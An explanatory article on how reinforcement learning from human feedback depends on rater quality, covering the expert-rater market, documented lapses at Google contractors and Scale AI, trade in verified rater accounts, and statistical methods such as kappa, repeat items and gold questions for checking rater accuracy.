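# Human feedback for AI training when qualified expert raters are scarce

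## How ratings train a model, and why qualified raters run short

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' output. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent, but it will reproduce a bad answer as readily as a good one. So developers show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person thinks is better, and adjust the model until it writes more answers of the preferred kind. Raters are the people whom a developer, or a firm working for one, pays or asks to judge a model's output.

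The method relies on people finding it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core intuition for why the method works so well. It is plainly true for a birthday poem or a holiday itinerary, but less clear for a dose of a heart drug, a long proof or a change to a large program, where two answers can look equally competent to anyone who could not have written either. As models take on harder work, fewer people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A developer who cannot find or afford those people has to ask people who know less and then work out how much to trust their ratings.

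### From two answers to a trained model

A rater reads two answers to a prompt (the user's question or request) and picks the better one. Developers often get both answers by running the same model twice. According to Lambert, raters most often answer on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", sometimes with a tie in the middle. Early work at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Developers usually reduce the rating to a binary signal before training. The resulting preference label records only which of the two answers the rater judged better for that prompt.

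A label records which of two answers a rater preferred, but not why. A pharmacist who chose answer A because answer B gave a wrong dose produces the same label as a passer-by who chose A because they liked its bullet points. The label also only compares the two answers with each other. Both may be wrong, as Lambert points out, and a model can still learn from a label that picks the less wrong one.

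Nobody could rate every answer a model will ever write, so developers generalise from the labels they have. They train a second model, the reward model, to read a prompt and an answer and put out a single number, higher for the kind of answer that raters preferred. The usual link between those numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

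P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the gap between the scores counts. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or 0.73: raters should choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of three gives 0.95.

The reward model starts with more or less arbitrary scores. The formula gives the probability of the label that the rater chose, and training shifts the scores to make that label more probable. The less probable the label was, the larger the shift. In the example, a label for A already had a probability of 0.73, so it widens the gap between the scores by an amount proportional to the remaining 0.27. A label for B, perhaps from a rater who missed an error, narrows the gap by an amount proportional to 0.73. On this pair,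 which the reward model already ranks correctly, one mistaken label therefore shifts the scores about 2.7 times as much as one correct label. Over many labels on similar pairs, the shifts balance out when the predicted probability equals the share of raters who chose A. The reward model therefore learns how often raters prefer an answer, which matches how good the answer is only if the raters can tell which is better. If they are guessing, the share is one half and the scores end up equal.

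The language model then writes answers to new prompts, and the reward model scores them in place of the raters. A reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. No person looks at most of these answers. A modest number of labels therefore influences a very large number of outputs, including answers to questions no rater saw.

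Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). They keep a frozen copy of the language model and divide the probability that the model in training gives an answer by the probability that the frozen copy gives it. The logarithm of this ratio, times a constant, replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula, and training raises it for the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. DPO makes training much simpler, but it doesn't improve the labels, and a rater's mistakes affect the language model directly instead of through a reward model.

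### When a rater's competence matters

Rater accuracy, written *p*, is the probability that a rater picks the answer that is actually better on a given kind of task. A rater who flips a coin has a *p* of 0.5, and one who regularly falls for confident, well-laid-out errors can score lower. Accuracy depends on the kind of task, so a dermatologist might have a *p* of 0.9 on rashes and little more than 0.5 on tax law. Expertise is also defined relative to the task. An expert has training in its exact subject, a near-expert has training in an adjoining subject, and a non-expert has training in neither.

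All of this assumes that one of the two answers is better regardless of what the rater thinks, which is doubtful for much of what raters do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes a rating might serve.

Ratings might extend the designers' own judgement. The designers know what they want but lack the time to compare a hundred thousand pairs of responses, so they hire people to choose as they would have chosen. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its makers at OpenAI wrote in 2022 that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On this view, a good rater reproduces the designers' choices, and a rater who disagrees with them is wrong.

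A rating might instead be evidence about something the designers do not already know. They then have a reason to change their minds when a rater disagrees with them, so they have to consider what the rater is in a position to know. For difficult subjects, Coyne advises giving priority to raters with the relevant expertise, and perhaps leaving the others out. But raters need no special qualification to provide evidence about what a community finds offensive if they are a representative sample of that community, as in an opinion poll.

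The third possibility is that a representative group of raters has the authority to decide how a system behaves because of who they are, much as a legislature might. Coyne interprets "jury learning" this way. In that 2022 proposal by Gordon and colleagues, the developer decides which groups' labels should determine a verdict, and in what proportions. Nobody on such a jury can be inaccurate in the sense of *p*, because there is no correct answer apart from the jury's decision.

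Expertise therefore matters most when ratings are evidence about a fact. It can also matter under the extension view, through what Coyne describes as nesting. If the designers want the model to get cardiology right, the rater who best extends their judgement is someone who knows cardiology, whether or not the designers do. Most expert rating is probably of this kind, since a software company has no opinion of its own about drug doses for its raters to imitate.

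Even on factual questions, the rater's competence sometimes doesn't matter. Lambert describes preference data that developers build without any rater, by pairing a correct solution to a math problem with an incorrect one, or an answer that follows a checkable instruction with one that ignores it. Some errors are also obvious to anyone. Competence matters most when one answer is factually better but a non-expert can't see why and no program can check it.

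In practice, one label tends to mix several kinds of judgment. InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a rater given that instruction cannot know whether to report company policy, personal opinion or community standards. Coyne recommends splitting the rating into separate dimensions and choosing raters for each. A developer short of experts could then reserve them for the factual dimension, but the dimensions are not independent. Whether medical advice is helpful depends on whether it is right, and a non-expert asked only about helpfulness will still reward a clear, friendly, mistaken answer.

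### The market for expert raters

Developers are spending heavily on people who can judge specialised work. The largest figures for 2026 come from Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI models. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025, according to Riley (2026), *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. In June its co-chief executive, Brendan Foody, put annualised revenue above $2 billion. Leading AI laboratories have been the main buyers of such data so far. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, has grown faster from a lower base. Two people familiar with its finances put its annualised revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion gross, against $550 million in January and $5–10 million a year earlier, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest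 AI Companies, Documents Show*. Handshake and its rivals hire lawyers, doctors and holders of PhDs on contract to grade models' answers. Investors have also backed smaller suppliers such as Snorkel AI, which raised $350 million in September at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to the headline of Deutscher (2026), *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia next year and hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

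Much of this money goes to the contractors. Mercor pays 30,000 of them a total of more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Over a full year, the total would be nearly $1.5 billion, or roughly 70% of Mercor's revenue, though the pay and revenue figures come from different months. The $133 average covers every profession and any number of hours, so it is a poor guide to what a cardiologist earns.

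Published hourly rates further down the market are low. Fraizer (2025) reported in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters to Google, started generalists at $16 an hour and paid $20 or more to "super raters", most of whom held a master's degree or a doctorate. Fraizer notes that the $20 rate is well below the average pay of Americans with similar qualifications. A few months later, HR Grapevine (2025) reported that super raters earned $28–32 an hour on GlobalLogic's own payroll and $18–22 through subcontractors.

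Revenue and valuations are evidence of demand, but they do not by themselves establish a shortage, since a market can grow quickly and still meet every order. Lambert's account of buying preference data is better evidence of a shortage. Lambert describes data suppliers as "supply-limited" and says that access to them has depended on personal connections. Suppliers give priority to customers with large budgets and famous names. Customers who want mathematics or coding data have to book weeks ahead and often cannot postpone, because suppliers schedule their people much as laboratories schedule scarce computing time. Developers also cannot easily stockpile expert labels. Labels work best on answers from the model being trained or a close relative of it, so each new model needs new labels.

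Foody (2026) claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but Mercor sells access to that network and pays only 30,000 of them, or 0.6%, on a given day. Foody also counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone, each with work that nobody has yet tested models on. If those 30,000 people were spread evenly, each occupation would have fewer than forty. The real spread is surely uneven, so some occupations must have almost nobody.

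Some qualified people have also sat idle. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a fiercely worded opinion piece by Casilli that should be read with some caution, cites a year-long investigation by the news outlet Africa Uncensored. The investigation found that Scale AI, another large supplier, had recruited thousands of highly credentialed "AI tutors" and then left them without work for months while people on minimal wages carried on. If that is right, there are enough people with degrees, but too few who are trained in the exact subject, free that week, matched to the task by the supplier and available at a price the buyer will pay. Much of the shortage may come from matching and price, which are easier to change than the number of specialists.

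### Two documented lapses

In December 2024 GlobalLogic passed on a new instruction from Google to the contractors who rate answers from Gemini, Google's family of language models. Previously, raters were to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to rate, such as those on coding or mathematics. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background who gets a niche cardiology question. The new guidelines read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a prompt if the text was missing or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. TechCrunch, which broke the story, had seen internal correspondence in which one contractor said they had thought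 the point of skipping was to pass the task to someone better qualified.

Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* includes Google's reply. The company said that raters comment on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that accuracy would not necessarily suffer, since raters were supposed to judge only what they understood.

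That answer is partly fair, since someone with no medical training can see that a response ignored half the question or mangled a table. But rating only the parts one understands is harmless only if the form scores each part separately. If a rater has to give one overall verdict, the parts they understood decide it, and a well-formatted wrong response wins. Keeping the ratings out of training doesn't remove the problem, because a team that uses them to measure progress could mistake polish for accuracy and change the model accordingly. The notes could repair some of this if someone later discards the flagged ratings or sends them to a specialist, but Google's statement did not mention what happens to the notes.

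The practice seems to predate the rule. OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans* cites a 2023 Bloomberg report that contractors without specific expertise were assessing Google's chatbot on subjects from medication doses to state laws, with deadlines as short as three minutes for some tasks.

Since then the GlobalLogic workforce has shrunk, from 1,800 in January 2025 to about 1,400 by May, according to Fraizer, after hundreds of layoffs and a fight over a union. Later that year Google's contractors cut a further 200 people, mostly at GlobalLogic, where the super-rater programme required a master's degree or a PhD. Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, drawing on Wired, reports that Google has been working on an AI model to do the rating, and that many of the workers attributed the cuts to their complaints about pay. Either way, a client that lets go of raters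 with doctorates is not short of every kind of qualified person. The doctorates may have been in the wrong fields for the prompts, or the client may have expected a cheaper substitute.

The other case, Scale AI, looks worse. Scale ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" to train Google's AI systems, and was supposed to staff it with experts in the relevant fields. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, by Landymore, summarises internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 that Inc. magazine obtained. According to the documents, contributors flooded the programme with spam: gibberish, false information, and reasoning copied from ChatGPT. A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody verified the degrees. The manager also recalled a day when the team that assigned contributors sent over 800 spammers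 at once. Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, it told staff to refuse or remove contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, and supervisors ran submissions through a tool meant to detect AI-written text. Some of the people Scale caught came back by hiding their location.

Scale's spokesperson said that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed safeguards which caught spam before anything reached a customer. The documents and the former workers' accounts are strong evidence that many unqualified people got into a programme for experts. It is unknown how much of their work got past the filters and into Google's training data. Scale was evidently trying to grade its contributors: spreadsheets that it left open to the public marked people as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google,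 xAI Confidential Files*. Another file listed people whom Scale had banned by mistake, so the grading had errors too.

In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion. Google broke with Scale after the deal, and OpenAI began to phase out its work with the company within days, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). A laboratory has an obvious reason to keep its training material away from a supplier that is 49% owned by a competitor, so these departures do not show that Scale's data was poor. However, Casilli, citing TechCrunch, writes that Meta itself found the data below standard and turned to two of Scale's rivals, Mercor and Surge.

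The two cases are weak evidence that AI laboratories in general give expert rating work to whoever is available. Both concern work for the same client, both date from 2023 and 2024, and both became public through leaks, which seldom reveal the programmes that went well. Suppliers do have an incentive to use unqualified raters, because they lose money on every task left undone for lack of specialists, and a finished label looks the same whoever made it. Lambert adds that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had contracted for until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Spending has since moved towards firms that sell credentialed people, though the firms' own claims are the main evidence for those credentials. Laboratories could settle the question by publishing how they choose raters, but they hardly ever do. Lambert knows of no openly released model, as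 of 2026, whose makers have published all their human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it. The share of ratings in the newest models that come from humans rather than other AI systems is not public either.

### Rater accounts for sale

Buyers who insist on verified raters also have to contend with people selling verified accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an undercover investigation, looked mainly at accounts on Outlier, a rating platform owned by Scale. To open an account, a worker submits a name, address, phone number, identity document and tax details. Outlier pays according to the worker's country, so an account in Spain or Canada earns far more per hour than one in Kenya or India. Traders profit from that difference. Some registered owners sell their accounts outright, while others lend them to someone elsewhere who does the work, and the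 two split the wage. The person doing the work connects through a residential proxy, which makes the traffic appear to come from a private home in the right country and is harder to detect than an ordinary VPN.

The reporters posed as a Spanish buyer called "Bartolome" and paid $70 for an account, then another $30 for an add-on. They broke off when the seller asked for $50 more without having delivered anything. Some sellers in this market are evidently defrauding buyers. The reporters also posed as a Romanian account owner called "Tudor" and advertised for someone to do the work in exchange for 40% of the earnings. Six people in Kenya got in touch. One called the offer "not bad" but said that a Canadian owner was already giving him half.

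Nobody knows how common this is. One trader, in a messaging group of about 1,000 members, told the reporters that he prepares ten false accounts a day for work, but traders have every reason to boast. Briefly's *AI training is booming* relayed that Business Insider had found supposedly verified accounts for sale on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram, and internal documents showing that Scale had fought duplicate and fraudulent accounts for years. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor passes an identity check before seeing any work, and that it promptly investigates and shuts down suspicious accounts. The traders' complaints partly support this. One man, who said he ran a team covering mathematics, physics and chemistry, had lost forty accounts and could not work out how Outlier was catching them.

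A person using a borrowed account may still be a good rater. Another of the Kenyans, whose strength was mathematical problem-solving, had been working through an Italian's account and sent screenshots to prove it. He may well have been better at the job than the Italian, but the laboratory receiving the ratings could not judge his ability from the name on the account.

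## Testing whether raters can judge the task

A developer has to assess a rater's judgement from their work, because it can learn very little from an account name. It can compare the rater's labels with known answers, which is the only direct measure of accuracy, with labels from other raters or experts, or with the rater's own earlier labels.

### Credentials and pilot tasks

Credentials are easy to ask for, but they are best used to decide who gets a harder test. A medical degree makes it likely that its holder once knew some pharmacology. It doesn't show that the holder is the one doing the rating, that they read both answers, or that the question falls within the medicine they know.

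*DLawBench* (2026), a test of how well language models handle legal consultations, recruited 25 people to build its material. It chose them for their legal training, their ability to read Chinese or English legal documents, and the quality of their work on pilot tasks. Their pay was equivalent to about $25–40 an hour, and the legal experts who checked the results received $40–60.

A pilot is a sample of the real work, so it tests the skill the developer is paying for. Peer review organisers have similarly used trial reviews to pick novice reviewers. But someone qualified has to mark the pilot, and a good result on one task is weak evidence of how well a rater will do the next. The raters in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) all came from a professional labelling company, held bachelor's degrees, had at least two years' experience and had passed a pilot. At least four raters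 chose the same label for 89.9% of items on one of the six tasks, but for 44.8% on another, whose guidelines ran to more than 27,000 characters. A task's subject is also a rough guide at best to the expertise it needs. Two of the tasks used medical text but needed no medical training, because the guidelines defined each label by explicit patterns in the wording.

Raters also try hard during a trial. A rater who passed in March may be bored by June, so a developer has to keep testing raters while collecting their feedback.

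### Agreement is not accuracy

The most common check during collection is to give the same items to two or more raters and count how often they match. Percent agreement is the number of matching labels divided by the number of items. Suppose two raters each label 100 pairs of answers:

| | Rater 2 picks A | Rater 2 picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks A | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Rater 1 picks B | 6 | 44 | 50 |
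| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

They match on 46 + 44 = 90 pairs, so their percent agreement is 90%. But they would match on some pairs even if neither looked at the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Rater 1 picks A 50% of the time and rater 2 picks A 52% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick A on 0.50 × 0.52 = 26% of pairs and both would pick B on 0.50 × 0.48 = 24%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and

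kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. Most researchers would be pleased with 0.80.

Now suppose the pairs concern drug interactions, neither rater knows any pharmacology, and both tend to choose the longer and more confident answer. If that answer is usually wrong, they might both pick the worse answer on 70 of the 90 pairs where they agree. Each is right on the other 20 and perhaps half of the ten pairs where they differ, so each has an accuracy of 25%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Kappa is still 0.80, because the formula doesn't use the right answers.

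Good raters can also have low agreement. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent, match on only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs, for a kappa of about 0.36. A developer who dismissed them for low agreement would lose two useful raters. With more raters, a latent-quality model can sometimes estimate each person's accuracy from the pattern of matches.

Kappa also drops when one label is rare. If two raters each mark 95 of 100 answers as safe but flag a different five, they again match on 90. Chance agreement is now 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. That is reasonable for two raters who never flagged the same answer, but this sensitivity to rare labels makes it hard to compare kappas from tasks with different mixes of labels. Preference labels mostly avoid the problem if the developer shuffles which answer comes first.

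Published studies often report both percent agreement and kappa. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two expert annotators classified how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. They agreed on 77.5% of labels, with a kappa of 0.58. Kappa was 0.91 on whether a response contained an explicit apology, but 0.54 on what the chatbot did with its disputed claim. An average across questions can hide differences in how well raters answer each one.

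### Asking the same rater twice

A developer can also show a rater the same pair twice, some time apart, which requires neither an expert nor an answer key. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend this over having experts check raters' work in *How Humans Help LLMs*. In their model, a rater either judges a pair carefully or picks at random, and the developer wants to know how often they are careful. A rater who picks at random repeats their earlier choice half the time, while a careful rater should repeat it nearly always, so a moderate number of repeated pairs is enough to tell them apart.

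Expert checks are worse at distinguishing careful raters from coin-flippers when careful people disagree. Suppose that 75% of careful raters prefer answer A, and so do 75% of experts. A careful rater then matches a randomly chosen expert 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time, not much better than a coin-flipper's 50%. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated the best that any expert check could achieve on four preference datasets. On three of them, where many pairs were close calls, the expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels per rater. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, that means redoing 10–50% of them. The researchers point out that a company that could afford this could have the experts do the rating instead.

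Their method relies on careful raters being consistent, which is doubtful when two answers are similarly good. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had first rated one answer much better and 58.6% where they had rated it slightly better. The researchers kept only the strong preferences for testing models. The sample was small, and the task was largely a matter of taste. Still, if these participants were paying attention, careful raters' choices can look much closer to random than Liu, Wang and colleagues assume. Before dismissing raters for inconsistency, a developer should check that the repeated pairs have a clear winner.

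The opposite mistake is to trust a rater for being consistent. Someone who always picks the longer answer will pass every repeat.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated and near-repeated items in two public datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, one person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This may matter less than it seems, because it is hard to say what the right score for a greeting would be. The results from PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, are more worrying. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of raters' paired scores were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

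When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Raters in the more consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistent raters were not just adding random error that would cancel out. Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it with a questionnaire and has to give raters some items more than once.

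The study doesn't establish that the filtered verdicts are the right ones. A rater who scores nearly every prompt above 90 has little room to be inconsistent and also raises the average, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. Still, the 18.6% figure shows that many majority verdicts depend on which raters the developer keeps. Sending those prompts to someone better qualified seems safer than accepting either verdict.

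### How much expertise changes a judgement

The best-known measurement of the gap between experts and other clever people comes from GPQA, a set of 448 hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in a question's field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Language models have since scored higher than the experts. Rein and colleagues deliberately sought questions that outsiders could not answer by searching, so the gap is wider than it would be on everyday work. Answering a question is also a different task from comparing two answers to it. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that intelligence, time and a search engine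 can replace training in the subject.

Preference data could measure the gap more directly. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, the MultiPref dataset contains 10,461 pairs of answers with four labels each. Two labels come from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers, out of a pool of 227. Researchers could therefore check whether experts agree with each other more than they agree with crowd workers on the same pair. They can't use the official combined labels for this, because those follow the majority of all four people. If both experts prefer A and both crowd workers prefer B, there is no majority. *ResponseRank* leaves out ties, so it loses the pairs on which expertise made the most difference.

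Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, compared degrees of expertise. They hired five people, four with PhDs and one with a master's, to judge long, cited reports that AI systems had written in answer to research questions in computer science. In the near-expert setting, four of them picked existing questions that fell within or near their own field. In the deep-expert setting, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. Another language model, acting as a judge, scored the same reports. Hwang and colleagues measured how often the person and the AI judge ranked two reports the same way:

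| Quality judged | Near-experts | Deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of each passage to the question | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage of what the answer should contain | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether the citations support the claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Whether claims have full support from citations | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four scores | 66.7% | 58.7% |

Agreement rose by 11 points on relevance, barely changed on coverage and citation accuracy, and fell on the overall score and on whether claims were fully supported. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people who know the literature have more specific expectations about how much support a claim needs.

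These figures compare raters with an AI judge, not with a right answer, so they don't measure accuracy. The samples are also small, at 60 pairs for near-experts and 75 for deep experts. Even if every pair were independent, the 11-point gap would be only about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The questions differed between the two settings, and so did one of the systems that wrote the reports.

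A follow-up gives firmer evidence that depth of expertise matters. Hwang and colleagues asked raters to revisit 151 cases in which they had disagreed with the AI judge about relevance, and showed them the judge's reasoning where it was available. In both settings, raters kept their own answer only 15–17% of the time. But near-experts more often switched to the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the disagreement subjective. This difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.004). It isn't clear who was right, but near-experts evidently rely more on the explanation they are shown when they reconsider.

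The paper's practical advice is to match the rater to the purpose. Near-experts may be the better choice if a developer wants to know what a general researcher would think of a report. To check whether the details are right, the developer should find people who know the topic and perhaps let them write the questions.

### When experts disagree

Checking raters against an expert works only if another expert would have given much the same label, and often they wouldn't. Hwang and colleagues' experts gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of pairs, counting as a disagreement any pair that just one of them called a tie. Agreement rose to 73.1% when they compared only a strong system with a weak one, so some of the disagreement arose because many reports were about equally good. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a medical and scientific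 AI product, set minimum levels of agreement in advance, and its experts failed to reach them. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two raters, was 0.75 on sepsis but 0.20 on immunology, although the immunology figure rests on just 16 claims.

Low agreement can mean that the items are hard or that the raters are careless. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests a way to tell which. The researchers sorted texts by whether different language models gave them the same label. Subject specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, and 60% where the models disagreed. Attentive non-experts showed a similar drop. Crowd workers agreed less on the easy texts, and their agreement did not fall as much on the hard ones. Raters who agree much more on easy items than on hard ones are probably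 reading them, while low agreement on both suggests inattention.

Some disagreements between experts may involve no mistake. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to use eight five-point scales to score 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing what the points meant. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.40 as poor. Disagreement was widest on replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and narrowest on those about ADHD.

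The lowest figure was for how clear a reply was about the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, and explained in an interview that they gave high marks only when the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Neither had misread anything, but they wanted different things from the reply, so the average of their scores represents a standard that neither holds. More raters would not fix this, and Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would either, since one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible clinical view.

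This is convincing for that scale, but less so for the study as a whole. An intraclass correlation is also low when the replies are all about equally good, because there is little real difference for raters to detect. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so the study cannot show whether they were applying consistent standards or would have scored the same reply differently another time. The paper is also unclear about the direction of its harm scales, since it describes 5 as the best score on every scale but later takes high harm scores to mean more harm. If the psychiatrists were unsure too, some of their disagreement on harm came from mistakes in using the scales.

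Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their clinical approach before they start, and that developers keep the resulting ratings separate instead of averaging them. Asking narrower questions might help as much. The two psychiatrists would surely agree on whether a reply contains a statement that it comes from an AI, because that is a matter of fact. But whoever designs the system should decide whether the reply ought to contain one, and Coyne's distinction between ratings as evidence and ratings as authority applies here.

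Experts agree far more on narrow questions. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten PhD-level raters judged whether AI-written reports met specific requirements fully, partly or not at all. Kappa was 0.841 across 3,695 judgements, before a third person settled the remaining differences. But narrow questions don't always produce high agreement. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts scored how far AI replies offered different kinds of emotional support. Their kappa, counting near misses as partial agreement, was 0.80 for soothing the user but 0.40 for endorsing them. With only 60 replies, the true value for endorsing could plausibly be as low as 0.04.

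Experts may also be unable to state their standards. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine people who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. They asked each person to write down their criteria, then tried to make a small language model imitate that person's scores. Adding the written criteria to a description of the person's background made the imitation worse for seven of the nine. This may be because the experts don't fully know how they decide, but they wrote the criteria after scoring, and the small model may have used them poorly. About three months later, the researchers had experts score some proposals again. Only 37.5% of scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. The paper doesn't give the number of cases, but its percentages are all multiples of an eighth, so there could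 have been as few as eight.

Combining these tests usually shows a developer why its experts disagree. An expert who gives the same label on a repeat, and differs from colleagues in the same direction each time, is probably applying a different standard. An expert who changes the label after seeing the source had made an error. If both experts change their labels on a repeat, the two answers are probably about equally good, and a tie would be the most accurate label. Errors are worth correcting, but when standards differ, the developer has to choose which one the model should follow. Developers who average the scores are also making a choice, usually without intending to.

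### Gold questions as a contract

A gold question is a task whose answer the developer already knows, mixed in unannounced with the rest. The number a developer needs depends on how fine a distinction it wants to draw. Suppose it wants to keep raters who are right 80% of the time and drop those who are right 60% of the time, and sets the pass mark at about 70%. By luck alone, some weak raters will pass and some good ones will fail:

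| Gold questions | Correct answers needed to pass | 60% raters who pass | 80% raters who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 38% | 12% |
| 20 | 14 | 25% | 9% |
| 50 | 36 | 5% | 6% |
| 100 | 71 | 1.5% | 1.1% |

Ten questions are close to useless for this purpose. About 55 keep both kinds of mistake near 5%. Halving the gap between the two groups roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. Telling 70% accuracy from 80% with the same confidence takes about 200.

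Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, also recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, partly because raters can game a small set. They want gold questions to have near-certain answers and to look like the ordinary work. To find such questions cheaply, they run an existing reward model over unlabelled pairs and take those it is most certain about. On most of the six datasets they tried, people's labels agreed with the reward model on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. The answer key may still contain a fair number of mistakes. If one gold answer in ten is wrong, an 80% rater scores 74% on average and a 60% rater scores 58%, so the developer needs about 90 questions to tell them apart instead of 55. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having human experts remove bad questions from the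 list.

The researchers tested the idea on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Some of the check questions were gold questions, and others told the rater which option to select. The researchers compared accuracy on the rest of the work between people who got every check right and people who missed at least one. The two groups differed more when the checks were gold questions, presumably because a rater who is skimming can still spot an instruction.

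A test gives raters a reason to take more care only if the result affects them. Liu, Cai and colleagues therefore treat gold questions as part of a contract, in which everyone gets a base wage and those who pass get a bonus. Raters know the rule and decide how hard to work. Extra care is worth the trouble only if it raises their chance of the bonus enough. Raters who are certain to pass or certain to fail gain nothing by trying harder, so the incentive is strongest near the pass mark. With more gold questions, the score depends less on luck, and a calculating rater can do just enough to clear the mark by a small margin. The developer should therefore set the mark only slightly below the quality it wants.

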